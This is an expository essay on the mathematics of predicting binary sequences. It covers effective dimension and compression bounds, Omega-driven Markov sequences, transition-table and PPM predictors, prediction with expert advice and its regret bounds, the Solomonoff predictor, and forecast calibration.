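We can use a good predictor to compress a sequence. To store the first N bits, we store N, the predictor's program and a list of the places where the predictor is wrong. To recover the bits, we run the predictor and flip its guess at each place on the list. If at most a fraction r of the guesses are wrong, with r no more than 1/2, there are about 2^(N·H(r)) possible lists, where H is the binary entropy, so specifying the right one takes about N·H(r) bits. At an error rate of 10%, the first million bits fit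 into about 469,000 bits.

This is the proof idea behind Leshem's coding bound, which concerns the information density of a sequence: the Kolmogorov complexity of its first n bits, divided by n. The density may never settle on one value. Lutz defines the effective dimension of a sequence through betting strategies and shows that it equals the lower limit of the density. It is 1 for Martin-Löf random sequences and 0 for computable ones. The upper limit is the effective strong dimension, and Leshem's bound is

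strong dimension ≤ H(r)

whenever some computable predictor has a long-run error rate of at most r.

The two dimensions differ when a source keeps changing. Suppose we toss a fair coin for a while, then a coin that lands 1 only 10% of the time, and keep alternating, with each stretch ten times as long as the last. *Effective Strong Dimension, Algorithmic Information, and Computational Complexity* proves that the two dimensions equal the lower and upper limits of the average entropy per toss. In this example, the average falls to about 0.52 at the ends of the biased stretches and rises to about 0.95 at the ends of the fair ones, so these are the two dimensions.

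Leshem's bound also gives a minimum error rate for a given density. If a sequence has a strong dimension of 0.9, every computable predictor's long-run error rate is at least 31.6%, because H(0.316) is about 0.9. A low density doesn't guarantee a low error rate. The sequence on which no computable gambler succeeds has density 0, yet every computable predictor is wrong on half of its bits. Someone who already has the sequence can compress it greatly, but the compression depends on facts about programs that no computable predictor can work out in time.

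To get bounds in both directions, we have to measure density by what computable gamblers can earn. Fortnow and Lutz (2003) do this in *Prediction and Dimension*. If the best gamblers can increase their capital at a rate of 2^(gN) over N bits, the dimension in this sense is 1 − g. With s as the best success rate that predictors can reach or approach, the bounds for binary sequences are

2(1 − s) ≤ dimension ≤ H(s).

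Fortnow and Lutz prove these results for predictors and gamblers that run in polynomial time, and state that they also hold for unrestricted computation. A predictor's success and a gambler's capital growth are both measured at their best moments, so a predictor must reach the rate s repeatedly but need not stay there.

If the best success rate is 75%, a gambler can bet 75% of the capital on the predictor's guess for each bit and 25% on the other value. A right guess multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. On average the capital grows by a factor of 2^0.189 per bit, so the dimension is at most 0.811. For the lower bound, Fortnow and Lutz turn any gambler whose capital grows by a factor of 2^g per bit into a predictor with a success rate of at least (1 + g)/2. If no predictor can do better than 75%, g can't exceed 0.5, so the dimension is at least 0.5.

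Both ends of this range occur. On the doubled Omega, a gambler can stake everything on each repeated bit and double the capital every two bits, so the dimension is 0.5. The dimension is 0.811 for a random sequence of tosses of a coin that lands 1 three times in four. The best computable error rate is 25% in both cases, but the doubled Omega has all its uncertainty in half of its bits, while the biased coin spreads it evenly. The best average log loss reflects this difference, at 0.5 bits per bit on the first sequence and 0.811 on the second. These values match the dimensions because, as John Hitchcock proved in a result cited by Fortnow and Lutz, their dimension can be characterised entirely by log loss.

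### A process with no best predictor

The best computable error rate is a lower bound that computable predictors may approach without reaching. *An Almost Perfectly Predictable Process with No Optimal Predictor* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2019) describes a random process for which, with probability one, no computable predictor reaches this bound.

The construction starts with a list of all computable predictors and assigns positions to each. The first predictor gets positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, which is half of the total. The second gets 2, 6, 10 and so on, a quarter of the total, the third gets an eighth, and so on down the list. The bit at position i then matches its assigned predictor's guess with probability only 1/i². These probabilities add up to less than 1.65 over the whole sequence, so with probability one each predictor is right at only finitely many of its own positions.

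The k-th predictor on the list therefore has an error rate of at least 2^(−k). Reversing its guesses at its own positions, which are easy to compute, lowers its error rate by exactly 2^(−k). The result is another computable predictor, so it is also on the list and can be improved in the same way.

Nevertheless, computable predictors can have error rates as close to 0 as we like. A predictor that contains copies of the first ten predictors on the list, and guesses the opposite of each one at the positions assigned to it, has an error rate of at most 1/1,024. With copies of the first twenty, the rate is below one in a million. No computable predictor reaches 0, because it would have to reverse every predictor on the list, and no program can generate a list of exactly the predictors that always halt.

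### Hard for one class of predictors, easy for another

Macleod and colleagues define predictability relative to a class of predictors, and a sequence may be much easier for one class than for another. They give the example of pi, whose binary digits a program can predict perfectly but a finite-state predictor can't. A finite-state predictor is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It guesses each bit from its current state alone, then uses the actual bit to move to its next state. A rule based on the last 20 bits, for instance, needs about a million states.

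Leshem proves that the gap between finite-state and computable predictors can be almost as wide as possible, even on a non-computable sequence. The construction starts with all binary words written in order (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on). This sequence is normal, meaning that every block of k bits occurs with frequency 2^(−k). The construction then flips each bit with a small probability, say 1%, using a random sequence to decide which ones. The result is still normal, but the flips make it non-computable. A program that generates the original words predicts the new sequence with an error rate of 1%, and no computable predictor can do better, while every finite-state predictor has an error rate of 50%.

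The proof treats each state of a finite-state predictor separately. Agafonov proved that if a finite-state machine selects infinitely many bits from a normal sequence, the selected bits also form a normal sequence. So for any state the predictor visits infinitely often, half of the bits that arrive while it is in that state are 1s. The predictor always makes the same guess in that state, so half of its guesses there are wrong. A table of block frequencies wouldn't reveal the pattern either, because each block of a given length appears as often as it would in fair coin tosses.

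## What can be learned by counting frequencies and transitions?

Unlike normal sequences, many non-computable sequences have biases that a program can learn by counting blocks of bits. For example, we can use Omega to build a sequence that has no bias in its single bits but a strong bias in its transitions from one bit to the next.

### A sequence driven by Omega

The first bit of the new sequence is the first digit of Omega. Each later bit depends on the next pair of Omega's digits. If the pair is 11, the new bit is the opposite of the previous one. Otherwise it is the same. If Omega began 0 01 11 10 00 11, for example, the new sequence would begin 001110.

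This sequence is non-computable. A program that computed it would also reveal which pairs are 11, so it could predict infinitely many digits of Omega with certainty, and Tadaki proved that no program can do that.

If we fed fair coin tosses into the same procedure, a quarter of the pairs would be 11. The output would be a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next bit depend only on a fixed number of the bits just before it. Here they depend only on the previous bit, which the next bit repeats with probability 3/4. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (2013) presents Levin and Zvonkin's proof that a procedure like this turns every Martin-Löf random sequence into one that is random for the output's probability distribution. If our sequence failed some test for the Markov chain, the inputs whose outputs fail it would make up a test for coin tosses, and Omega would fail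 that test, which is impossible because Omega is Martin-Löf random. So our sequence has all the long-run frequencies that the chain has with probability one. Alexander Shen proved the converse, that every random path of the chain comes from some random sequence of coin tosses, so the results below don't depend on any special property of Omega.

Half of the bits are 1s, because flips from 0 to 1 are as common as flips from 1 to 0. The majority rule, which guesses the more common bit so far, is therefore wrong half the time in the long run. But 00 and 11 each make up 3/8 of the neighbouring pairs of bits, while 01 and 10 each make up only 1/8.

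"Repeat the last bit" is wrong exactly where Omega's pair is 11, which is 25% of the time. No computable predictor does better in the long run, because whatever the earlier bits were, either guess has at least a 1/4 chance of being wrong. As on Omega itself, the gap between a predictor's error rate and its average chance of error shrinks to zero. *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* (Dębowski and Steifer, 2020) proves this for every computable predictor on every random sequence, using Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to guesses that depend on earlier bits.

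Learning the bias doesn't remove the non-computable part of the sequence. Leshem shows that for any computable predictor, the original sequence and the record of which guesses were wrong determine each other, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant. In our example, that record looks like the tosses of a coin that lands 1 a quarter of the time, and it contains nothing more that a computable predictor could exploit.

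### What the bias is worth

A predictor that assigns probability 3/4 to a repeat has a log loss of 0.415 bits when the bit repeats and 2 bits when it flips. If the bit repeats 3/4 of the time, the average loss is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits, which is the entropy H(0.25). A predictor that always assigns 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit each time.

No effective predictor can improve on that first forecast by more than a fixed number of bits in total, however long the sequence runs. This follows from Schubert's theorem that a sequence is random for a computable law exactly when that law is an optimal predictor for the sequence. Schubert also proves that the probabilities of an optimal computable predictor agree with the observed frequencies, so about 70% of the bits it gives a 70% chance of being 1 are 1s. A predictor can be calibrated in this way without being optimal. Stating 1/2 every time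 is perfectly calibrated on our sequence, since half of the bits are 1s, but it wastes 0.189 bits per bit.

A gambler can turn that difference into money. Suppose the gambler stakes half of the current capital on a repeat every time, so that a repeat multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a flip halves it. Over 100 bits with 75 repeats and 25 flips, one unit grows to

1.5^75 × 0.5^25 ≈ 480,000,

which is 2^(100 × 0.189), apart from rounding. The outcome varies a lot over so few bits, because each repeat in place of a flip triples the final capital. With 70 repeats it is about 2,000, and with 80 it is about 117 million. The gambler makes a profit as long as there are at least 64 repeats.

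A predictor that doesn't know the bias has to find out from the data whether repeats or flips are more common. It will get this wrong only if the share of repeats, which should be near 3/4, happens to be 1/2 or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that after n transitions is at most

e^(−2n(1/4)²) = e^(−n/8),

which drops below 1% at n = 37. The inequality is cautious here, and the exact chance after 37 transitions is about 0.05%.

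Measuring the bias takes much longer than detecting it. The same inequality requires about 26,500 transitions to estimate the share of repeats to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. A predictor that only has to guess bits doesn't need that accuracy, because it makes the same guesses whether repeats make up 60% or 90% of the transitions. Even under log loss, stating 0.76 instead of 0.75 adds only 0.0004 bits of loss per bit predicted. Weak biases are slow to learn. If repeats made up 51% of the transitions, it would take about 23,000 transitions to reach 99% confidence that repeats are more common.

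### The transition table

The transition rule, which learned 101010… almost at once, doesn't assume that the bias concerns repeats. Its counts form a table that can also supply probabilities. If N_ij is the number of times that bit j has followed bit i, the estimated probability of a 1 after bit i is

(N_i1 + 1) / (N_i0 + N_i1 + 2).

Suppose the data so far are 000111100001.

| Last bit | Times followed by 0 | Times followed by 1 | Estimated probability of a 1 |
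|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4/6 |

The last bit is 1, so the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 2/3 and guesses 1.

Adding 1 to each count never changes which bit has the higher estimate, so it doesn't affect the guesses, but it does affect log loss. If a 0 had followed a 0 three times out of three, the raw frequencies would put the probability of a 1 at zero, and the loss would be infinite if a 1 then appeared. Adding 1 to each count raises that probability to 1/5. The idea goes back to Laplace. According to *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025), this estimate is the best possible on average when each transition probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its worst-case performance is also as good as possible once there is enough data.

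Leshem proves that counting achieves the best computable error rate on two kinds of source. The first is a coin that lands 1 with an unknown computable probability p. On any random sequence of tosses, the error rate of the majority rule, which predicts the more frequent outcome so far, approaches the smaller of p and 1 − p, and no computable predictor does better. If p is not 1/2, the majority rule eventually always predicts the more likely outcome, so not knowing p adds only finitely many errors.

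The second kind is a Markov chain that goes from 0 to 1 with probability a and from 1 to 0 with probability b. In the long run, the share of 0s is b/(a+b) and the share of 1s is a/(a+b). The transition table's error rate approaches

b/(a+b) × min(a, 1−a) + a/(a+b) × min(b, 1−b),

which is again the lowest that any computable predictor can achieve. Our sequence has a = b = 1/4, and the formula gives 1/4. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, it gives 24%, while always guessing 0, the more common bit, is wrong 40% of the time.

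Counting transitions doesn't always improve the guesses. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the next bit is more likely to be 0 after both 0 and 1, so the table gives the same guesses as the majority rule, and both are wrong 14.3% of the time. The table still gives better probabilities, with an average log loss of 0.541 bits, compared with 0.592 bits for a predictor that counts only single bits.

Neural networks can learn this counting rule without being programmed with it. Bondaschi and colleagues trained networks to predict the next symbol of Markov chains, drawing new transition probabilities for every sequence so that memorising one chain would not help. A single-layer Mamba network, which reads a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory, gave almost exactly the add-one probabilities. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, needed two layers and matched the rule less closely.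 Mamba succeeded only if it had a component that combines each symbol with the few before it. For chains whose next symbol depends on the previous k symbols, this component had to span at least k + 1 symbols. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found that above certain thresholds in both network size and number of training examples, transformers estimate the probabilities of a new chain from the sequence they are given instead of memorising their training data.

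### How much context to use

A table with one bit of context can't fully capture the pattern in the doubled Omega, where each digit of Omega appears twice in a row. Half of the sequence's bits are 1s, and three in four of its transitions are repeats, because the two copies of a digit always match and neighboring digits of Omega match half the time. The table therefore ends up with the same entries as on our Omega-driven sequence, and has an error rate of 25% and an average log loss of 0.811 bits.

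Counting what follows each two-bit block distinguishes the two sequences. On the doubled Omega, a 1 always follows the block 01, because the value can only change at the start of a new digit, and that digit's second copy comes next. On the Omega-driven sequence, a 1 follows 01 only three times in four. With two bits of context, the average log loss on the doubled Omega falls from 0.811 to 0.689 bits, and longer contexts bring it towards the minimum of 0.5. The error rate stays at 25% because repeating the last bit is still the best guess.

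Longer contexts take more data to learn, because a table for contexts of k bits has 2^k rows to fill. Dębowski and Steifer give a bound on this cost. Over the first N bits, the table's total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed table of the same size, chosen with hindsight, by at most

k + 2^(k+1) × log₂(e²N) bits.

For the first million bits, this bound is about 92 bits with one bit of context and about 47,000 with ten. With fifteen, it is about 1.5 million. A predictor that assigned probability 1/2 every time would lose only a million bits, so the bound gives no useful guarantee with fifteen bits of context.

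Prediction by partial matching, or PPM, does not require choosing a single context length. John Cleary and Ian Witten introduced it in 1984 as a method of data compression, and Boris Ryabko later studied a version that mixes the tables for all context lengths. In Dębowski and Steifer's form, the table for k bits of context starts with weight 1/((k+1)(k+2)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each table's weight is then multiplied by the probability that the table gave to the data so far, and the forecast is the weighted average of the tables' forecasts.

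These weights shift quickly. Suppose that the first 100 transitions of our sequence contain 75 repeats, divided as evenly as possible between 0s and 1s. The table with one bit of context starts with a third of the weight of the table with none, but after these transitions it has about 30,000 times the weight of that table. Not knowing the right length adds little to the loss. The mixture always gives the data at least a sixth of the probability that the one-bit table gives them, so its total log loss is at most log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, higher. PPM can still be run despite the sum over infinitely many lengths, because all tables with contexts too long to have recurred give the same probability and a program can add up their weights exactly.

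### Which sources PPM can learn

PPM is optimal for every stationary ergodic source. A source is stationary if each block of bits has the same probability at every position. It is ergodic if, with probability one, the long-run frequency of each block is the same in every run. A source that tosses a coin once and repeats the result forever is stationary but not ergodic, because the frequency of 1s is 0 in some runs and 1 in others.

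Dębowski and Steifer prove that on every Martin-Löf random output of a stationary ergodic source, PPM's average log loss approaches the entropy rate of the source, and its error rate approaches the lowest that any computable predictor can achieve. The next bit from such a source may depend on the whole past, but Markov chains with long enough contexts approximate the source as closely as we like. PPM mixes the tables for every context length.

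Dębowski and Steifer's proof that low average log loss leads to good guesses on every random sequence also requires that the predictor never give the next bit too small a probability. They leave open whether this condition is necessary, but PPM easily meets it, since after n bits it never gives the next bit a probability of less than 1/(n+2)³. They also construct a computable forecaster whose probabilities are right on average, with probability one, for every stationary ergodic source, but which fails on one random sequence of tosses of a biased coin. The construction uses a program that can single out this sequence as the bits arrive. Each time the program signals, the forecaster switches the probability it gives to 0 with the one it gives to 1, for long enough to bring its error rate back up to one half.

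For PPM, the average gap between the stated and the true probabilities tends to zero. David Bailey proved in 1976 that no method can make the gap itself tend to zero for every stationary ergodic source. For any method, there is a source on which its forecasts keep going wrong, though the errors may become increasingly rare.

### Frequencies that no program can compute

These results hold even when the source's probabilities are not computable. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are non-computable, so a coin's bias could easily be too. If a coin lands 1 with probability Omega, the share of 1s in the tosses approaches Omega, even though no program can compute that number to arbitrary accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2.8 million tosses are enough to estimate Omega to within 1/1,024 with 99% confidence, and each further binary digit of accuracy requires four times as many. To predict the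 tosses as well as possible, a program only needs to learn whether Omega is above or below 1/2.

Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen proved a stronger result, which Porter (2019) extends in *Effective Aspects of Bernoulli Randomness*. If a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a coin with bias p, then some program that can read the sequence computes p to any accuracy requested. The program must determine when it has read enough to reach that accuracy, so an estimate that converges isn't sufficient by itself. It relies on a built-in whole number that limits how unusual the sequence can be. If this number is too small, the data may eventually show this, but no finite amount of data can confirm that it is large enough.

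*How much randomness is needed for statistics?* (2014) describes statistics as determining a probability law from the bits of a random sequence. Martin-Löf randomness is enough to make this possible, at least for coins.

### Approximating a law and identifying it

Suppose we want the exact law, in the form of a program that computes p. A learner names a program after each toss, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct one. This is possible if p is known to be a fraction. We list all fractions, and the learner always names the first one within some margin of the observed frequency. The margin shrinks slowly enough that p eventually stays inside it. Every wrong fraction earlier on the list falls outside the margin at some point, so the learner settles on p.

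Paul Vitányi and Nick Chater claimed in a 2013 preprint that a learner could do this for every computable p. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues, 2014) proved that this is impossible, and Vitányi and Chater later restricted their claim to narrower classes, such as the fractions. No algorithm can succeed for every computable p, even with a probability of only 1%. After any given number of tosses, an algorithm can have named only finitely many values, and there is always another computable value so close to p that the tosses so far would look nearly the same. The proof uses such values to make the algorithm err repeatedly.

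The same obstacle applies to Markov chains. Bienvenu and colleagues use an example much like ours, a source that repeats its last bit with probability 4/5. A frequency count will approximate 4/5 as closely as we like, but no single method can eventually settle on the exact law for every computable chain.

A sequence that is random for one law is always random for other laws too. Any output that is plausible for a machine M is also plausible for a machine that first tosses a coin and then, depending on the result, either prints 0s forever or runs M. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that may keep changing its answer, as long as every answer from some point on is a law for which the sequence is random. One algorithm does this for every sequence that is random for some computable law, although its answers may fit the data less and less well. A learner that could look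 up the bits of the halting sequence could settle on a single law.

A predictor doesn't need a precise estimate of the bias. On our sequence, the transition table starts to make the best possible guesses after a few dozen bits, long before there are enough bits to distinguish a bias of 75% from one of 76%.

### Frequencies without a limit

Some sequences have no long-run frequency to estimate. An example is a sequence of alternating blocks of 0s and 1s, each twice as long as the one before: 0, 11, 0000, 11111111 and so on. The share of 1s is 2/3 at the end of every block of 1s but approaches 1/3 at the ends of successive blocks of 0s, so it never settles. This sequence is computable, but replacing the first bit of every block after the first with successive binary digits of Omega makes it non-computable and changes at most 19 of the first million bits.

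The majority rule does badly here because the old value stays in the majority for about a third of each new block. The rule's error rate therefore swings between 1/3 and 1/2 forever. Transitions remain easy to predict, because almost every bit is the same as the one before it. The rule "repeat the last bit", starting with a guess of 0, makes exactly one error in each block after the first, whatever Omega's digits are, so it makes 19 errors in the first 1,048,575 bits.

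Transition frequencies can also fail to settle. Suppose we build the Omega-driven sequence in blocks of doubling length and reverse the rule in every second block, so that a bit repeats only if Omega's pair is 11. Repeats then make up 75% of the transitions in one block and 25% in the next. A table that counts all past transitions is wrong 75% of the time in the first third of each block, until the new transitions outweigh the old, and its overall error rate swings between about 42% and 50%. A table that counts only the latest 1,000 transitions gets very close to the best achievable rate, which is still 25%, because it adapts within about 500 bits of each change and the changes become increasingly rare. But on a source that never changes, discarding old data makes the estimates less accurate.

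A forecaster can also state a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) develops a theory in which a forecast can be an interval and a sequence can be random for that interval. A single fixed interval can serve as a simpler description of a complicated, changing source. Intervals aren't always a simplification, though, because some sequences are random for a computable interval forecast but not for any more precise computable forecast.

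## What can be guaranteed when nothing is assumed about the source?

A transition table that counts the whole past works best on a source that never changes, while a table that counts only the latest 1,000 transitions works better on one that changes. When the kind of source is unknown, a learner can run both tables and any other available predictors, and rely more on those that have made fewer errors. This method, called prediction with expert advice, has a guarantee that holds on every sequence of bits.

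Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) point out in *How to Use Expert Advice* that no method does better than random guessing in the worst case, so the guarantee can't be about the error rate itself. They instead compare the learner with the best of a fixed set of predictors, which they call experts. An expert can be any rule, good or bad. The learner's regret is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best expert on the same bits.

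### Weighting the experts

Each expert starts with a weight of 1. After each bit, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss). The loss is the probability that the expert gave to the wrong value, so a definite guess has a loss of 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. The learning rate η is a positive number that sets how quickly the weights of inaccurate experts shrink. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.

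Suppose the bits so far are 11011011, and η is 0.5.

| Expert | Errors so far | Weight | Next guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 | e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 6 | e^(−3) ≈ 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 at every third place, 1 elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weights add up to 1.42. Only the first expert guesses a 1, so the learner's probability for a 1 is 0.37/1.42, or 26%. If the ninth bit is a 0, the first expert's weight drops to 0.22 and the other two weights don't change.

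To turn this forecast into a definite guess, the learner tosses a biased coin and guesses 1 with probability 26%. The coin is necessary because, for any learner that guesses by a fixed rule, there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right on at least half of that sequence's N bits, so the learner's regret would be at least N/2.

### The regret bound

With K experts and N bits, the learner's expected number of errors exceeds the best expert's by at most

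ln K / η + ηN / 8.

If η is small, the first term is large because the learner is slow to abandon bad experts. If η is large, the second term is large because the learner reacts too strongly to luck. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln K / N), the rate that *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026) also uses, and the bound is then

√((N/2) ln K).

For N = 10,000 and K = 100, the learning rate is 0.061 and each term of the bound is about 76. On average over its own coin tosses, the learner therefore makes at most about 152 more errors than the best expert, or 1.5% of the bits. At this rate, an expert with 100 more errors than another has about 1/430 of the other's weight.

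The proof tracks the total weight of all the experts, which starts at K. Leshem gives the full proof for a more general case. The learner's loss on each bit is the weighted average of the experts' losses, so when the learner does badly, experts with much of the weight have done badly too, and the total weight falls. By Hoeffding's lemma, a loss of ℓ on one bit multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). If the learner's loss over all N bits is L, the final total is therefore at most K × e^(−ηL + η²N/8). The final total is also at least the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−ηL*) if that expert's loss is L*. Combining these limits and taking logarithms gives the bound.

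None of these steps uses any property of the bits, so the bound holds whether or not a program can produce them. In the Omega-driven sequence, a bit repeats unless Omega's next pair of digits is 11. If "repeat the last bit" is one of the 100 experts and gets 2,500 of the first 10,000 bits wrong, the learner's expected number of errors is at most 2,652. The bound also holds on Omega itself, but there the best expert is wrong about half the time in the long run, and so is the learner.

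These are expected errors, and unlucky coin tosses can make the learner's actual number of errors higher. By the version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows guesses to depend on earlier bits, there is at most a 1% chance that the tosses add another 152 errors over 10,000 bits. This holds even if somebody chooses each bit after seeing all the earlier guesses, but not the current toss.

The bound is close to the best possible. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show this with experts that guess at random and bits that are fair coin tosses. On average, any learner then makes 5,000 errors in 10,000 bits, while the best of 100 such experts makes about 125 fewer. No method can therefore guarantee a regret below about 125 in this case. As N and K grow, the ratio between the upper and lower bounds tends to 1.

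If N isn't known in advance, a learner can lower its learning rate as it goes. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives this method a regret bound of √(N ln K), which holds at every N and is about 215 in our example. The regret can be much smaller if one of the experts is very good. When the best expert's loss L* is known beforehand, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues get a bound of √(L* ln K) + ½ log₂ K, which is about 25 if the best expert makes only 100 errors.

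### Infinitely many experts

Leshem extends the method to an infinite list of experts that contains every primitive recursive predictor. The loops in these predictors have a number of steps fixed in advance, so the predictors always halt, and a program can list them all. The list includes the majority rule, the transition table, PPM (the mixture of tables for all context lengths) and every finite-state predictor.

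No program can run infinitely many experts at once, so they join one at a time. Numbered from 0, expert e joins after 2^e − 1 bits, so expert 0 is there from the start and expert 10 joins after 1,023 bits. Expert e has a starting weight of 1/((e+1)(e+2)), and these weights add up to 1 over the whole list. For the bits before an expert joined, the learner counts that expert's loss as equal to the learner's own, so the missed bits count neither for nor against the expert. The learning rate falls by a factor of √2 whenever a new expert joins, but the learner keeps all past losses.

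The regret against expert e is then at most 2^e plus a term that grows like √N, so the regret per bit tends to zero. Leshem's exact formula gives about 4,860 extra errors against expert 10 over the first million bits. Of these, 1,023 come from the bits before the expert joined and about 3,540 from its small starting weight.

In the long run, this one computable predictor therefore does at least as well on every sequence as every primitive recursive predictor. Since PPM is on the list, the mixture also reaches the best computable error rate on all the stationary ergodic sources that PPM can learn. Now suppose the bits come from two coins. One lands 1 90% of the time and supplies the bits at positions whose binary form has an odd number of 1s. The other lands 1 10% of the time and supplies the rest. Half of the bits are 1s, so the majority rule doesn't help. But some expert on the list uses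 the schedule to predict and is wrong only 10% of the time, so the mixture's error rate also falls to 10%. Leshem proves that this works for any primitive recursive schedule that switches between finitely many independent sources of this kind, even if the fraction of bits from each source never converges.

No single expert on the list could replace the mixture. Leshem proves that for any primitive recursive predictor, such as PPM, there is a source on which that predictor is wrong 99% of the time and the mixture is wrong only 1% of the time. For PPM, one such source makes each bit the opposite of PPM's guess, except for a random 1% of the bits. The list also includes the predictor that reverses PPM's guesses, and the mixture learns to follow it.

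The predictor can take extremely long to include a useful expert. If the list is ordered by program length, a 100-bit program may be around expert number 2^100, and it would join only after about 2^(2^100) bits. Leshem offers the construction as a proof that such a predictor exists, not as a practical algorithm. In practice, one would choose a short list of promising experts and use the finite bound.

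The same method can't cover all computable predictors. No program can list exactly those that always halt, and a cleverer mixture wouldn't help, because every computable predictor has a defeating sequence that some other computable predictor predicts without error. For the same reason, the mixture isn't primitive recursive. If it were, its defeating sequence would be primitive recursive too, and an expert on the list would predict that sequence without error. Adding the mixture to the list and mixing again would produce a new mixture with the same problem.

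### The Solomonoff predictor

A mixture can include every computable predictor if the mixture itself doesn't have to be computable, as with the Solomonoff predictor. Its definition uses a universal computer that reads fair coin tosses as its program and prints bits as it runs. M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the string x. After seeing x, the Solomonoff predictor gives the next bit a probability of M(x1)/M(x) of being 1. Short programs count for more because coin tosses are more likely to produce them. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1.

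Sterkenburg explains that M is also a mixture of all the probability laws that a program can approximate from below, and these include every computable law. The guarantee is in terms of log loss, and its proof takes only two lines. Let P be a computable predictor with weight 2^(−k) in the mixture, where k is roughly the length of its program in bits, and let P(x) be the product of the probabilities that it gave to the bits of x. Since M(x) is a sum that includes P's contribution,

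M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) × P(x), and therefore −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + k.

The two logarithms are the total log losses of the Solomonoff predictor and of P. So the Solomonoff predictor's total loss never exceeds P's by more than k bits, on any sequence of any length. If P has a program of 1,000 bits, the excess averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction over the first million bits, and this bound shrinks as the sequence gets longer. On the Omega-driven sequence, for example, the Solomonoff predictor's average log loss approaches 0.811 bits, the lowest that any computable predictor can achieve.

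The argument works for any mixture. With 100 experts of equal weight, the regret in log loss is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long the sequence, whereas the bound on extra errors grows with √N. The proof requires every predictor to have some weight, but it doesn't require shorter programs to have more. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that it does much to support Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg also notes that even when the regret is small, the mixture's probabilities may not converge to the correct bits on a sequence where one predictor's do.

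However, no program can compute the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts, and Sterkenburg shows that none can even approximate them from below, by estimates that only rise toward the true values. Suppose one could. We feed the predictor 1s until the approximation shows that it gives the next 1 a probability above one half, which must happen because it learns the sequence 111…. We then make the next bit a 0, return to feeding it 1s, and repeat this forever. This procedure is a program, so the sequence it produces is computable. Yet the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half just before infinitely many of the 0s, contradicting the fact that it learns every computable sequence.

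A program can still produce a series of estimates that converges to each forecast, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and there is no way to know when to stop. Anyone using the forecasts has to stop at some estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and some sequence defeats it, as with any other computable predictor.

### Why it still cannot predict Omega

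Because the Solomonoff predictor is non-computable, it can do things that computable predictors can't. For example, it predicts the halting sequence almost perfectly. A short fixed program can print the first million bits of that sequence if it is given a 20-bit count of how many of the first million programs halt. The weight of those bits in M is therefore at least about 2^(−20), reduced by a constant factor for the fixed program, and the total log loss is at most about 20 bits plus a constant. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so the number of errors has the same bound.

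Omega has no such short description. Coin tosses produce a program for its first n bits with a probability of about 2^(−n), the same as the probability that they produce the n bits directly.

On the bits of Omega, even the Solomonoff predictor, the most powerful in this theory, never gets more than a constant number of bits ahead of always stating 1/2. The proof uses a gambler who starts with one unit and bets at even odds. Before each bit, the gambler bets a share of the capital on each possible value equal to the Solomonoff predictor's probability for it, and throws away anything left over. After a string x of n bits, the capital is exactly 2^n × M(x), which a program can approximate from below. Vovk and Shen, in *Prequential Randomness*, use a universal betting strategy, which does at least as well, up to a constant factor, as any other whose capital a program can approximate from below.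 For fair coin tosses, its capital stays bounded on exactly the Martin-Löf random sequences. Omega is one of these, so the gambler's capital on Omega is also bounded, by 2^c for some constant c. The Solomonoff predictor's total log loss on the first n bits of Omega is therefore at least n − c, while always stating 1/2 gives a loss of n.

### Calibration on an arbitrary sequence

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so unlike regret, it doesn't depend on a choice of experts. To measure it, we group the bits by the forecaster's stated probability of a 1, and compare the number of 1s in each group with the expected number. If the forecaster said 70% a hundred times and 64 of those bits were 1s, that group adds |64 − 70| = 6 to the calibration error, which is the sum over all groups. A forecaster is calibrated if this error becomes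 negligible compared with the number of bits.

No forecaster that follows a fixed rule can be calibrated on every sequence. The statisticians Philip Dawid and David Oakes both showed this in 1985. Their counterexample is the forecaster's defeating sequence, in which the next bit is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The forecaster's calibration error over the first N bits of this sequence is at least N/2.

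Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, found that randomness removes the problem. If the forecaster draws its forecast at random, say from 49% and 51%, an opponent who knows the method but can't see the draw can't tell which side of one half the forecast will be on. They constructed such a forecaster that is calibrated in the long run on any sequence. According to Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, a forecaster doesn't need the random draw if it may state a narrow interval instead of a single number.

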